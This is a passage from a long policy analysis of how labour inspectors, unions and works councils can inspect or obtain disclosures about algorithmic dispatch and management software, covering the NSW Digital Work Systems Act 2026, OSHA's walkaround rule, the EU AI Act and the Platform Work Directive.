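The governor assented to the Act on 18 February 2026, but only the parts that let SafeWork write the guidelines took effect that day. The power to require assistance cannot start until at least a month after SafeWork publishes the first guidelines.

SafeWork NSW set out three stages of consultation. It would first ask selected organisations how firms use digital work systems and what practical problems the power might cause, then consult them again while drafting the guidelines, and finally open the draft to public comment for four to six weeks. Consultation was under way by June 2026, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. SafeWork had not published a draft by then, and it appears that by early December it had not issued final guidelines and the government had not named a start date. Even if SafeWork had published a draft on 1 December, four weeks of comment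 and a month's wait would mean the power could not start until about the end of January 2027, with no time allowed for reading the comments.

SafeWork can issue interim guidelines, or guidelines for only one class of workplace, worker or work. Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws* adds that officials can't use the power in a class of workplace until guidelines cover it. The power could therefore take effect one industry at a time. The government has promised specialised guidelines for food delivery, so the power might cover riders before warehouse workers, or riders might wait longer while SafeWork writes the extra guidelines.

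Sources differ on whether the duties must also wait for the guidelines. SafeWork expects everything else in the Act to start after the guidelines appear. Holding Redlich's *NSW Digital Work Systems Act 2026* (2026) argues that only the inspection power is tied to publication and that the government could bring in the duties earlier. If Holding Redlich is right, the government could already have required businesses to consider the four risks while SafeWork worked on the harder question of inspections.

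### The argument over the bill

The proposal took about four years to become law. In 2022 a committee of the state's upper house recommended using safety law to regulate how software allocates work. The Greens tried to add a duty to another bill in June 2025 and lost. The Labor government put its own version into a workers' compensation bill that August, but Parliament removed it. The government tried again in November with a separate bill, which passed narrowly, with amendments, on 12 February 2026.

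Ministers argued mainly from the experience of gig workers. The NSW Government's *Putting Safety First in the Digital Age*, a press release about the vote, cites workers who said that apps had penalised them for taking breaks or refusing an unsafe route. It also counts more than 366 incidents involving food delivery riders in the state, seven of them fatal. These figures show that the work is dangerous, but not how many of the incidents were related to an algorithm, since careless drivers also hit riders. The release doesn't give the period covered or the number of trips.

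The accounts MPs quoted in the debate are more relevant, though weaker as evidence. In his speech *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025*, Labor member Warren (2026) read out what a Canberra delivery driver had told a federal inquiry. The driver said the algorithm "takes note" of declined jobs and the app threatens to deactivate people delayed by traffic. The driver would know about the threats, but could only guess at what the software did with declined jobs. Someone would have to inspect the system to find out, which is a decent argument for the inspection power.

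Unions NSW's *New bill protects workers from AI excesses* (2026) called the law a breakthrough for "hundreds of thousands of workers". Unions NSW secretary Mark Morey emphasised holding employers responsible when digital systems cause harm. In a speech on the same bill, another Labor member, Hagarty (2026), described American shops where cameras flagged workers of colour as suspicious, and said that unions in New South Wales would be able to demand the data behind such conclusions. The Act is slightly narrower than that, because it gives officials help to access and inspect a system only over a suspected breach of safety law. To take away a copy of the data, they must rely on the older right to documents.

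Hagarty's other example fits the law better. He had stood with warehouse workers at Erskine Park in western Sydney when the supermarket chain Woolworths proposed productivity targets set by an algorithm. An official with the new power could ask how the system calculated a target, and whether it allowed for the distance between shelves or a worker's need to rest.

Opponents objected much more to the inspection power than to the duties. In *Minns Labor Government grant unions access to businesses' digital systems* (2026), Sloane, Singh and James of the state opposition called the power unprecedented and predicted that businesses would wake up to unions knocking on their doors. Their claim is hard to reconcile with SafeWork's view of the old right, though the duty to help is a real change for employers. The opposition took credit for the 48 hours' notice.

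Employers had several distinct worries, and the government's replies deal with some of them better than others.

The first worry was that unions would search a firm's systems for something to complain about. The treasurer, Daniel Mookhey, told the upper house that "Permit holders cannot go on a fishing expedition through a work system", because whatever they inspect has to be relevant to the breach they suspect. That is a fair description of how an entry begins, but it is less convincing about what happens next, given the change of October 2025. An official who is properly inspecting the dispatcher and notices a screen that ranks riders by how few breaks they take can start to inquire into that too. Most people would probably want her to, but employers are right that the law allows one visit to lead to several inquiries.

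The record of the union's representatives in Queensland's mines is mildly reassuring about how often unions would abuse the power. But the law there dealt with gas and falling rock, and a union has more to gain from seeing how an employer sets staffing levels than from inspecting for those hazards.

The second worry was security. HR Leader's *The legal implications of the Digital Work Systems Bill* quotes Michael Byrnes, an employment lawyer, on the concern that entry might lead to "unwarranted and damaging incursions into the IT systems of employers". The guidelines could deal with much of this by having the firm's own staff operate the system while the official watches and asks questions, without ever getting a login. The drawback for the union is that the employer's staff would choose which screens to open.

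Confidentiality is a harder problem. Greenwood (2026), in *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, told Business NSW's members that "What is seen can't be unseen". The government replied that the 2011 Act's protections for data and privacy still applied, as did its penalties for misusing inspection powers, and Warren said that there were also safeguards for intellectual property. Penalties may deter an official from passing on a pricing formula, but she would still know it when she next negotiated with the firm. The British Parliament accepted the same risk in 1919, when it let dockers' representatives read cargo books. Greenwood also admitted that Business NSW lacked experience with the different kinds of software its members use, all of which SafeWork has to write rules for.

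Someone could accept every duty in the Act and still want only state inspectors to inspect the software, because they are neutral, can compel answers and don't negotiate pay with the firm. The case for letting unions inspect it as well depends largely on whether the state has enough inspectors who can understand the software's settings, and on who tells them where to look.

The amendments did not win over the bill's opponents. Bran Black of the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, told HR Leader that the bill "should have never passed", though he was thankful for its guardrails. Of these, unions have most reason to dislike the 48 hours' notice. It gives a firm time to find the right employee and hide other people's data, which helps everyone, but it also gives the firm time to change a setting back before the inspection.

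### The national review

Other Australian states could copy New South Wales through the model safety laws, a template maintained by the national body Safe Work Australia. Each state decides whether to adopt it. The Best Practice Review examined the template in 2026, and right of entry and emerging risks came up in its consultation, according to Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review consultation summary* (2026).

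The ACTU welcomed the Review's report on 19 October in *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). According to the ACTU, the Review recommends a national strategy on AI and emerging technologies that would address surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control over their jobs. These issues overlap heavily with the risks in section 21A, but a strategy is much weaker than a duty because a firm cannot breach a strategy.

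The ACTU reports that the Review supports stronger rights of representation and consultation. That could mean anything from more training for elected safety representatives to a national version of the New South Wales power. The ACTU goes further, arguing that unions should be able to hold employers accountable when a regulator is unable or unwilling to prosecute. An official with that right could take her photograph of the settings history to court instead of giving it to SafeWork and hoping that SafeWork prosecutes.

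The Review could eventually affect New South Wales too. If Safe Work Australia adds similar provisions to the model laws, the state's minister must review the 2026 Act and determine, among other things, whether the model laws set a higher safety standard for workers. The minister's review might lead the state to strengthen its law, or a less sympathetic government might use it to replace the law with a milder one.

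The upper house also required a second review, which does not depend on the model laws. It begins 12 months after the review provision starts, and the minister must table a report in Parliament within 18 months of the same date. If the first guidelines cover only one or two industries, or firms spend the year disputing them before the Commission, the minister may have few completed inspections to review.

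## What can state inspectors see, and what part do worker representatives play?

A state labour inspector could probably find out more about a delivery firm's dispatch system than a union official could. Inspectors have much the same powers in most countries, based on the list in the International Labour Organisation's *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce* (1947). By May 2016, 145 countries had ratified it, including Australia, Italy and Spain but not the United States.

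### Powers written for factories

Inspectors may enter a workplace "freely and without previous notice at any hour of the day or night", according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database (1947). They normally tell the employer they have arrived, but needn't if doing so would harm the inspection. An inspector could therefore watch the dispatcher at work during Saturday dinner, when a union official in New South Wales may find the office shut. A surprise visit is less useful if the servers and engineers are in another country. It also can't reveal a setting that someone changed back last week, unless the firm kept a record of changes.

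Inspectors can demand and copy only the documents that national law on working conditions requires an employer to keep. In 1947 these were documents such as wage books and registers of hours. If no law requires a firm to keep an algorithmic system's old settings, the firm can discard them and truthfully tell inspectors that it has none.

Inspectors can also question the employer or the staff, alone or in front of witnesses. This may be their most useful power for inspecting software, because an engineer might explain in private why the punctuality offset went from two points to five, but not in front of his manager. However, the inspector has to know that the offset exists before asking about it.

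Finally, inspectors can take samples of materials and substances for analysis. Software is neither, although the Convention also allows any examination or test that an inspector considers necessary. The nearest equivalent to a jar of dust would be an export of job offers. Suppose the dispatcher sets impossible delivery times on 2% of shifts. An inspector who checks $n$ shifts chosen at random will miss the problem with probability

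$$(1 - 0.02)^n$$

which is 36% for 50 shifts and about 2% for 200. She could also just copy every shift, which nobody can do with dust. If the firm chooses the shifts, the calculation is worthless.

Inspectors can order an employer to fix defects in "plant, layout or working methods" that they reasonably believe threaten workers' health, subject to any right of appeal. A dangerous offset is plausibly a defect in working methods, but a union official in New South Wales who found the same offset could only report it.

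Most inspections of software will probably begin with paperwork. Holding Redlich's *NSW Government Bulletin* (2026), written for state agencies, expects inspectors to ask whether an agency allocates work by a digital system and has assessed the effects on stress and fatigue. They can then ask whether anyone checks that the safeguards work. An agency that rents its software must still be able to explain how the software works and why it is configured as it is. This helps an inspector with no technical training, because having to refer the question to the supplier is a poor answer. But even a well-presented risk assessment could be wrong about how the system behaves.

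### From complaint to findings

Worker representatives take part in state inspections by complaining beforehand, accompanying the inspector, and learning the result.

The Convention requires inspectors to keep the source of a complaint secret, and even to avoid hinting that a complaint led to the visit. This is harder with software, because if an inspector asks for the history of one rider's account, the firm will guess who complained. It would be better to ask for the history of every account in the district, which would also let the inspector compare the rider's account with others.

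In the United States, the federal safety agency, OSHA, has been arguing with employers for over a decade about who may accompany its inspectors. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets a representative "authorized by employees" join the physical inspection, known as the walkaround. A 1971 regulation required this person to work for the employer, with an exception for outsiders, such as safety engineers, whom the inspector thought reasonably necessary. In 2013 OSHA advised that workers without a union contract could choose someone from a union or community group. A Texas court ruled in 2017 that this advice contradicted the regulation, though it thought OSHA's reading of the Act was valid.

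OSHA therefore rewrote the regulation. The new rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), took effect on 31 May 2024. It lets workers choose an employee or an outsider to represent them. An outsider may qualify through knowledge of the hazards, experience of similar workplaces or language skills, but the inspector must still find good cause to consider that person reasonably necessary to an effective and thorough inspection.

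A former dispatch engineer could presumably qualify. But the employer can restrict employee representatives' entry to areas that contain trade secrets, and a room where staff run a dispatch system may well be one. The right also covers only the physical inspection. If the inspector takes away a month of logs to study at her desk, the engineer has no right to take part, although that is when the inspector would most need the engineer's help.

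The rule is still in force, but it has had little effect. *Walk Like a CSHO* (2026), by Sidley, a law firm that advises employers, reported "little to no use" of the rule by federal inspectors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber v. OSHA* (2024) describes a lawsuit by business groups, who argue that the rule lets union organisers into non-union workplaces. The Chamber still listed the case as pending in mid-2026. OSHA's July 2026 rulemaking agenda did not include a repeal, according to the list in J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

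A July 2026 ruling on another subject may affect the lawsuit. The federal appeals court that covers Texas struck down OSHA's requirement that employers record certain work-related mental illnesses. Amundsen Davis' *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Mental Health Recordkeeping Rule* (2026) explains that courts will no longer accept the agency's reading of an unclear law just because it is reasonable. The walkaround rule may survive without that deference, since the 2017 court found support for it in the Act's own words. Beveridge & Diamond's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* (2026) reports that the government has asked the appeals court for a narrower remedy but has not contested its reading of the law. If the ruling stands, inspectors will have fewer records they can use to connect a monitoring system to stress.

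States that run their own safety agencies must have rules at least as effective as OSHA's. Michigan and Kentucky have adopted versions of the walkaround rule, and California proposed one in February 2026. California's modified text of July would apply the good-cause test only to people who are neither employees nor union representatives. But in an area with trade secrets, the workers' representative would have to be someone who works there or whom the employer has authorised to enter (National Law Review, *Cal/OSHA Opens Comment Period on Proposed Modifications to ‘Walkaround Rule’*, 2026).

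Representatives have weaker rights to learn what an inspector found. The Convention requires national authorities to publish yearly statistics, but it doesn't require inspectors to report back to the people who complained. Inspectors must also keep commercial secrets, even after leaving the job. National laws often go further. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires inspectors to give workers or their representatives the factual information they need to stay informed about workers' safety. American employers must post a citation near the place where the violation happened. This works in a warehouse, but a violation in dispatching riders is hard to tie to a place, and few riders would pass the notice.

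### What European authorities may demand

The EU's AI Act gives authorities powers much better suited to software, though they apply to fewer systems. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to monitor or evaluate workers, allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits, or make decisions about promotion, dismissal or other terms of work. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the list. Dispatch software that considers only distance might not be covered, and a hand-written rule that isn't AI wouldn't be.

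The company that makes a high-risk system, called the provider, must write technical documentation for the authorities. The documentation must cover what the system is designed to optimise, how much its parameters matter, foreseeable risks to health, and changes made over the system's life, and it must include signed and dated test reports. An inspector could learn from it that the dispatcher is designed to optimise punctuality, among other things, and that an offset controls how much weight punctuality gets. But if the delivery firm bought the dispatcher and chose the offset itself, the provider's documentation would probably not include the chosen value, five.

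Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules on products, full access to this documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation they need for their work. If the documentation isn't enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. A union has none of these powers, but like anyone else it can complain to the market surveillance authority.

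The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the recitals, which give the reasons for the amending law, the EU wanted to clarify which bodies benefit from Article 77 and how they cooperate with market surveillance authorities. The Commission had proposed that these bodies send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which would get the documents from the company if necessary. This could spare a small equality body a legal dispute with a platform, or it could delay the body's access to the documents.

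National authorities were due to gain their enforcement powers under the EU AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. That page was written before the Act was amended, but the amendments do not seem to have moved the date. They did postpone the duties on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in employment, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' summary of the provisional text. For about 16 months, authorities can therefore demand documentation that companies have no duty to write. Even after that, a system already on the market will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly.

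Some employers will come under the Commission's AI Office. The Office has sole charge of most systems that a corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model, and of the group's own use of them. An employer outside the group that uses such a system still answers to its national authority. If that authority asks the AI Office to act on the system itself, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

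The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers only platforms, but it applies whether or not their software counts as high-risk. According to its recitals, labour inspectorates, like workers' representatives, have lacked information on how the algorithms work. Platforms must now describe their automated systems to authorities that ask, even if another company runs the software. In proceedings under the directive, courts or authorities must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, so a platform could not refuse simply because the material was a trade secret.

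Article 6 requires countries to train their authorities and give them access to technical expertise in algorithmic management, so that they can find platforms that wrongly treat workers as self-employed. A country could therefore comply by lending an engineer to the officials who handle employment status, without giving its safety inspectors any technical help. National laws were due by 2 December 2026, according to EU-OSHA's *Directive 2024/2831/EU* (2024), so it is too early to judge what countries have done.

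### What labour inspectorates have done so far

In 2024, California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million under a state law on warehouse quotas. The law, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of any quota they must meet and of what may happen if they miss it. The Commissioner's office investigated two Amazon warehouses, at Moreno Valley and Redlands, with help from the Warehouse Worker Resource Center, a local workers' organisation. Amazon argued that it had no quotas to disclose because it assessed workers against their peers. The office disagreed and counted 59,017 violations, fining the company about $100 for each. Amazon appealed.

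The dispute was over what counts as a quota. If a worker can lose her job for being among the slowest, she has a target, even though it changes with her colleagues' speed and nobody can tell her in advance what it will be. The Commissioner could reach that view without inspecting the software, because the violation was the failure to provide a description of the quota. For the same reason, the fine doesn't show whether the required speed was safe.

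Spain's labour inspectorate has imposed much larger penalties, including a fine of about €79 million on Glovo in September 2022 over some 10,600 riders whom the company had treated as self-employed. Inspectors in such cases have to establish whether the platform directs the work, and since 2021 Spanish law has presumed that delivery riders are employees if a platform manages them through an algorithm. Evidence that an app scores riders and controls their access to jobs helps to prove that the platform directs them, and inspectors can gather it without finding out whether a particular weight in the score makes people ride dangerously. In December 2024 Glovo announced that it would move its Spanish riders to employment contracts, a bigger change than any inspection of its app's settings has achieved.

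The Italian inspectors who queried Foodinho's live database examined the software in more depth than either case required, but they worked for a data protection authority.

### Too few inspectors, and the wrong specialists

The International Labour Organisation has suggested one inspector for every 10,000 workers in rich market economies. OSHA has put the number of federal and state safety inspectors in the United States at about 1,850 for 130 million workers, or one for every 70,000.

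OSHA's inspections also fell by 20%, from 29,229 between April and September 2024 to 23,531 in the same months of 2025, according to a letter critical of the agency that Haynes Boone's *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* describes. The Convention requires inspectors to be independent of changes of government, but even in a country that complies, a new government can cut their budget.

SafeWork NSW has committed to hiring about 20 inspectors who specialise in psychosocial risks, such as stress and bullying, and Holding Redlich expects their work to include digital systems. New South Wales has more than four million workers, or over 200,000 for each of these inspectors. Ordinary inspectors can also ask about software, so actual coverage is somewhat better than that. But inspectors who specialise in psychosocial risks may not know how to query a database.

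The Convention addresses this, at least on paper, by requiring countries to involve qualified technical experts in inspection, such as specialists in medicine, engineering, electricity and chemistry. Data analysts would fit easily among them. One analyst could serve a whole inspectorate and use what they learned at each firm to decide what to ask the next. A union, by contrast, might need its own analyst for a single dispute, and in New South Wales it has no clear right to bring one in.

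### Who should do the inspecting?

The state inspector is much better placed than worker representatives to settle a question like whether five points is a dangerous offset. She can question the engineer in private and order the firm to change the setting. Employers also have less reason to fear her, because the Convention forbids her to have any interest in the firms she inspects. A court would probably give her findings more weight for the same reason.

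An inspector may never come. A union hears within days that an app has started allowing less time for each trip, and it can keep asking about the change after an inspector would have moved on to another case, such as a collapsed scaffold. Union representatives may also be more willing than inspectors to doubt the paperwork, as they were in Queensland's coal mines. But unions reach few workplaces where they have no members, and the riders most afraid to complain may work in those places.

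This is a strong reason to have both state inspectors and worker representatives, and to require the state to respond when a union finds something. Queensland's mining law already includes a version of this duty. For software, the union would ideally give the inspector a date and a setting to check. An inspector with 200,000 workers to cover is far more likely to act on "the offset changed on 14 March" than on a complaint that the app has become unfair.

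## What must employers and platforms tell worker representatives?

Disclosure laws require firms to explain their software to worker representatives, usually in writing. Unlike union officials in New South Wales, the representatives don't have to suspect a breach first. Without this information, riders may notice that an app has started to rush them but can't see why, and their union may not be able to tell an inspector which setting to check or for what date.

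The European Union's Platform Work Directive has some of the most detailed rules of this kind. It covers companies that use automated systems to organise work that customers order through an app or website, such as food delivery and ride-hailing. Most EU countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing it into national law. Germany, Spain and Italy also have older laws that cover ordinary employers.

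### The written description

Article 9 of the directive requires a platform to describe two types of system. An automated monitoring system tracks or evaluates people's work. An automated decision-making system takes or supports decisions about matters such as job offers, pay, working time and suspension. Because the definition includes systems that only support decisions, a platform can't avoid the duty by having a manager click "approve". The definition doesn't mention AI, so it also covers simple programs.

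For a monitoring system, the platform must explain what it tracks, why and how, and who receives the data, including other companies in the same group. For a decision-making system, it must give:

- the categories of decision that the system takes or supports
- the categories of data and the main parameters that the system takes into account, and the relative importance of those parameters
- the grounds for suspending or closing an account, refusing payment or doing anything similarly harmful to the worker

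"Relative importance" is probably the most useful phrase in the article. A platform that only lists deliveries, ratings and availability as factors in a score tells riders almost nothing. With percentages like those in Foodinho's excellence score, a union could estimate how much taking Saturday evenings off would lower a member's score.

Workers get a concise version of the information by their first working day and can ask for the full version. Workers' representatives get the information on all relevant systems in a "comprehensive and detailed form". The platform must provide it before it starts using a system and before any change that affects working conditions, the organisation of work or the monitoring of performance. Representatives can also ask for it at any time.

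The directive doesn't define "comprehensive and detailed", and it also requires the document to be in plain language, which will be hard to combine with a full account of an optimiser. Article 9 doesn't require source code, logs or test results. So the platform still writes the description that representatives receive, although it is more detailed than the one riders get.

### What the delivery firm would write

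Suppose the imaginary delivery firm operates in an EU country that has adopted the directive and writes its Article 9 document honestly. The union wants to know about the punctuality offset, which the firm raised from two percentage points to five on 14 March.

The number five probably wouldn't appear, because the firm could argue that the offset helps determine how important punctuality is, and that it only has to report that importance.

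Even an accurate figure for importance could mislead the union. In the formula that Meituan's engineers published, the weight on punctuality rises when deliveries run late and fades when they are on time. Suppose the app operates for 100 hours a week and deliveries run late only in the busiest 20. In those hours, the new offset raises punctuality from a third of the total weight to a half. In the other 80 hours its share stays close to zero. The weekly average before the change is therefore

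$$\frac{20 \times 33\% + 80 \times 0\%}{100} \approx 7\%$$

and afterwards it is 10%. (These figures are invented.) A firm that reported weekly averages would tell the union that punctuality had gone from 7% to 10%. That would be true, but nobody would guess from it what had happened to riders at Saturday dinner.

The union might also say that the firm should have told it about the change before 14 March, because the change affected working conditions. The firm could reply that the change was routine, since its staff adjust such numbers every week. The directive doesn't say how large a change has to be before the platform must report it. Requiring notice of every change wouldn't help much, because a union that received 40 notices a month would soon stop reading them.

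A more practical approach is for the union to ask for the document every month and compare the copies. It could then learn that something changed between February and April, though not the exact day or who changed it.

The document would also leave out results, so it would list the firm's grounds for closing accounts but not how often the firm closes one by mistake. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. A platform with that record could still list reasonable grounds for closing accounts.

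A list of parameters also doesn't show what a system leaves out. Simet and Bacciarelli also describe a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders by cutting their access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. An entry reading "reliability, 40%" would have accurately described a system like that. A representative who sees such an entry should ask what counts as a missed shift.

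Some workers lose their income without anyone closing their account. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers on online marketplaces who remain available for months while invitations from clients dry up. Wang asks whether workers and regulators will be able to see such harm clearly enough to challenge it. There may be no single decision for a worker to ask about. Under the directive's recitals, workers should be able to get an explanation for "the lack of a decision", which seems to cover a job offer that never came. But Article 11, which creates the right to an explanation, mentions only decisions. Courts can use recitals to interpret a law but not to add to it, so a court may have to settle whether the right covers these workers.

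Under Article 17, platforms must tell representatives how many people work through them and, on request, the average weekly hours and income of those who do so regularly. A union could look for a slow loss of work in these statistics, but averages can hide large cuts to a minority's hours. If 1,000 riders average 30 hours a week and the dispatcher halves the hours of 100 of them, the average falls only to 28.5. If those 100 riders then work too little to count as regular, they drop out of the figures and the average returns to 30. Representatives can ask for further details of the figures, and it would help to ask how the hours are spread among riders.

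### Assessments and evaluations

The directive also requires platforms to give representatives their data protection impact assessments. Under EU data protection law, a firm must carry out such an assessment for any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe the use, justify it, and set out the risks and safeguards. Ordinarily, the firm doesn't have to show it to anyone but the regulator.

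Article 8 of the EU's Platform Work Directive classes platforms' monitoring and decision-making systems as high-risk, so platforms must carry out a data protection impact assessment. The platform must seek the views of workers and their representatives during the assessment and give the representatives the finished version. The assessment could reveal more than the Article 9 document because the firm has to write down what might go wrong. But the firm could also use a consultant's generic template with few changes. Even a careful assessment may cover leaks of riders' locations in more detail than safety risks such as riders running red lights.

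Article 12, which applies to the red lights, requires a platform to evaluate the risks that its systems pose to workers' safety and health, including accidents and stress, and to consult representatives about them. Under the recitals, the platform should also make this evaluation available to representatives. The article also forbids platforms from using the systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers. After the crashes in April, the union could ask for the evaluation that covers the offset. If there were none, the platform would probably be in breach, as with the workload assessment in New South Wales.

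Under Article 10, platforms must evaluate how their systems' individual decisions affect workers, at least every two years and with the involvement of workers' representatives. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must act to prevent such decisions in future, which may mean changing the system or stopping its use.

This is probably as close as the directive comes to letting representatives examine what a system does. How much they can examine depends on what "involvement" means, which the directive does not define. Representatives might help choose which weeks of job offers the firm analyses, or they might only receive a finished draft two days before a meeting. They should insist on choosing the weeks themselves.

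The directive also protects the platform's own evaluators from dismissal or discipline for doing this work. This matters because an analyst inside the firm is more likely than anyone in the union to discover that five points is dangerous, and she should be able to say so safely. The two-year interval between evaluations is a weakness, because a firm that finished one in February might not evaluate the March change for nearly two years.

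### An expert at the platform's expense

Platforms must consult workers' representatives before making decisions likely to introduce an automated system or substantially change its use. The representatives can object but have no veto. Article 13 entitles them to technical help from an expert of their choice, as far as they need it to examine the matter and form an opinion.

If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's expenses, provided they are proportionate. The European Commission's 2021 proposal set the threshold at 500. Countries may limit how often representatives can ask for an expert. According to the recitals, where several unions represent the workers, they should choose one expert together.

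The representatives choose the expert, whereas the official in New South Wales will probably depend on one of the firm's own employees. The platform pays the expert but can dispute the bill. Coal miners avoided such disputes by paying the checkweighman themselves, but few delivery riders' unions could afford a data scientist.

An expert would notice that a weekly average is a poor measure of how much punctuality matters, and would ask for hourly figures. But the directive gives representatives a right to an expert's help with information and consultation. It doesn't entitle the expert to log in, query the database or replay a Saturday's orders. If the firm supplies a table of hourly figures, the expert can judge whether they are plausible and consistent, but can't confirm that they came from the live system.

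### Less for the self-employed

Only representatives of "platform workers", meaning people who have an employment relationship or whom the law treats as having one, have the right to an expert. Representatives of self-employed riders can obtain the Article 9 document, the data protection assessment and the results of the two-yearly evaluation, and can ask the platform to review decisions about individuals. They can do these things only to protect riders' personal data. The directive gives them no right to consultation or to the safety evaluation.

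The 250-worker threshold may make this worse. If "workers" in Article 13 has the same meaning as in the rest of the directive, a platform with 5,000 self-employed riders and 200 employed ones could argue that it doesn't have to pay for anybody's expert.

A platform therefore has one more reason to keep its riders self-employed. The directive counters this by presuming that riders are employees if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. Those facts include the use of automated systems, so the Article 9 document could become evidence. A firm's lawyers will know this when they draft the document, and may prefer wording that suggests the software only passes on information to riders.

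Representatives also need to hear from riders, who have no shared workplace where they can meet. Platforms must provide a channel through which workers can contact each other and their representatives, and must not monitor it. The directive protects representatives and complainants from retaliation as well. If someone can show facts that suggest a platform dismissed them for using their rights, the platform must prove that it had another reason.

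### Four countries out of 27

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the directive's deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report on a count by the news site EUobserver. Estonia did so with a dedicated Platform Work Act. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

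According to Simet and Bacciarelli, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published even a draft by the day before the deadline. France was drafting a law, but its labour minister had said it would be late. The Czech Republic expects the main provisions of its Platform Work Act to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*.

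The delay matters because a directive binds governments, not private companies. Until a country adopts it, a union there generally can't rely on Article 9 to demand the document from a privately owned platform. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that on deadline day the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can also take them to court. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for adopting a directive on whistleblowers late, a sum that a country of that size can afford.

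Governments could also use the new laws to weaken existing ones. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions fear some countries plan to weaken existing labour law. Article 26 forbids countries to use the directive as grounds for reducing the protection that platform workers or their representatives already have. This matters especially where representatives already have stronger rights than the directive gives them.

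### A works council that can say no

Germany is late in implementing the directive, but its Works Constitution Act gives some representatives more power than the directive would. Under section 87, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts have long read "designed to" as "capable of", so the rule covers most software that records what each employee did. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

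Section 90 requires the employer to inform the works council in good time when it plans to use AI in work processes, and to provide the necessary documents. Since 2021, section 80(3) has also treated an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess AI. The employer pays for the expert, even if it has fewer than 250 workers, but the two sides must agree on the expert and the cost. For software without AI, the works council has to show that it needs an expert.

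A works council can use its right to refuse to bargain for other rights. For example, it could agree to a new dispatching system on condition that the employer logs every change to the settings and lets the council's expert read the log. No disclosure law in this section guarantees that.

The right under section 87 depends on monitoring, though. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees using ChatGPT at work. The employees used it in a browser through private accounts, so the employer couldn't monitor what they did. The Act also protects only employees, so a self-employed rider has no works council. A subcontractor's employees may elect one at a firm that doesn't run the dispatcher.

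In September 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, asked the government for a bill that would require food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. The resolution isn't binding, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). If such a bill became law, the works council that could object to the offset would be at the company that controls it.

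### Spain and Italy

Spain amended Article 64 of its Workers' Statute in 2021, in the same reform that presumed delivery riders to be employees. The article now requires any company with a works council, whether or not it is a platform, to tell the council the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms or AI systems that affect decisions about working conditions or about getting and keeping a job.

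The phrase "rules and instructions" may cover more than the directive's "main parameters". It clearly covers a hand-written rule that blocks an account, and a union could argue that it also covers an instruction to aim five points above the past average. But Article 64 doesn't require the company to say how important each parameter is. The company must provide information at appropriate intervals, with no fixed timetable or format. The article also doesn't provide for a paid expert on algorithms. Works council members can examine the information they receive, but they have no new way to test it.

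Italy's transparency decree of 2022 was more demanding. Employers had to tell workers and their unions about automated systems that supplied relevant information for decisions such as hiring, assigning tasks and dismissal, or for monitoring. Employers had to explain the system's logic and the main parameters used to program or train it, and report its accuracy, how they measured it, and any potentially discriminatory effects. Workers could request further information through their union, and the employer had 30 days to reply.

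Reporting a system's accuracy is valuable because it covers how well the system works as well as how the employer intended it to work. For example, if a union learned that software had wrongly flagged 8% of riders for fraud, it could raise those errors with the employer.

In 2023, less than a year after the decree took effect, Italy narrowed it to fully automated systems and exempted those protected by industrial or commercial secrecy. A system may now fall outside the decree if a manager approves whatever it recommends, and almost any dispatch software contains something its owner considers secret. The EU directive also covers systems that only support a decision, so Italy's new law on platforms must go further than the decree, but the decree still governs other workplaces, such as warehouses.

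### When the employer isn't a platform

Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* objects to giving people under similar automated control different safeguards because one works through a platform and the other for a conventional organisation. A productivity target set by an algorithm in a warehouse can exhaust someone as much as a delivery app can.

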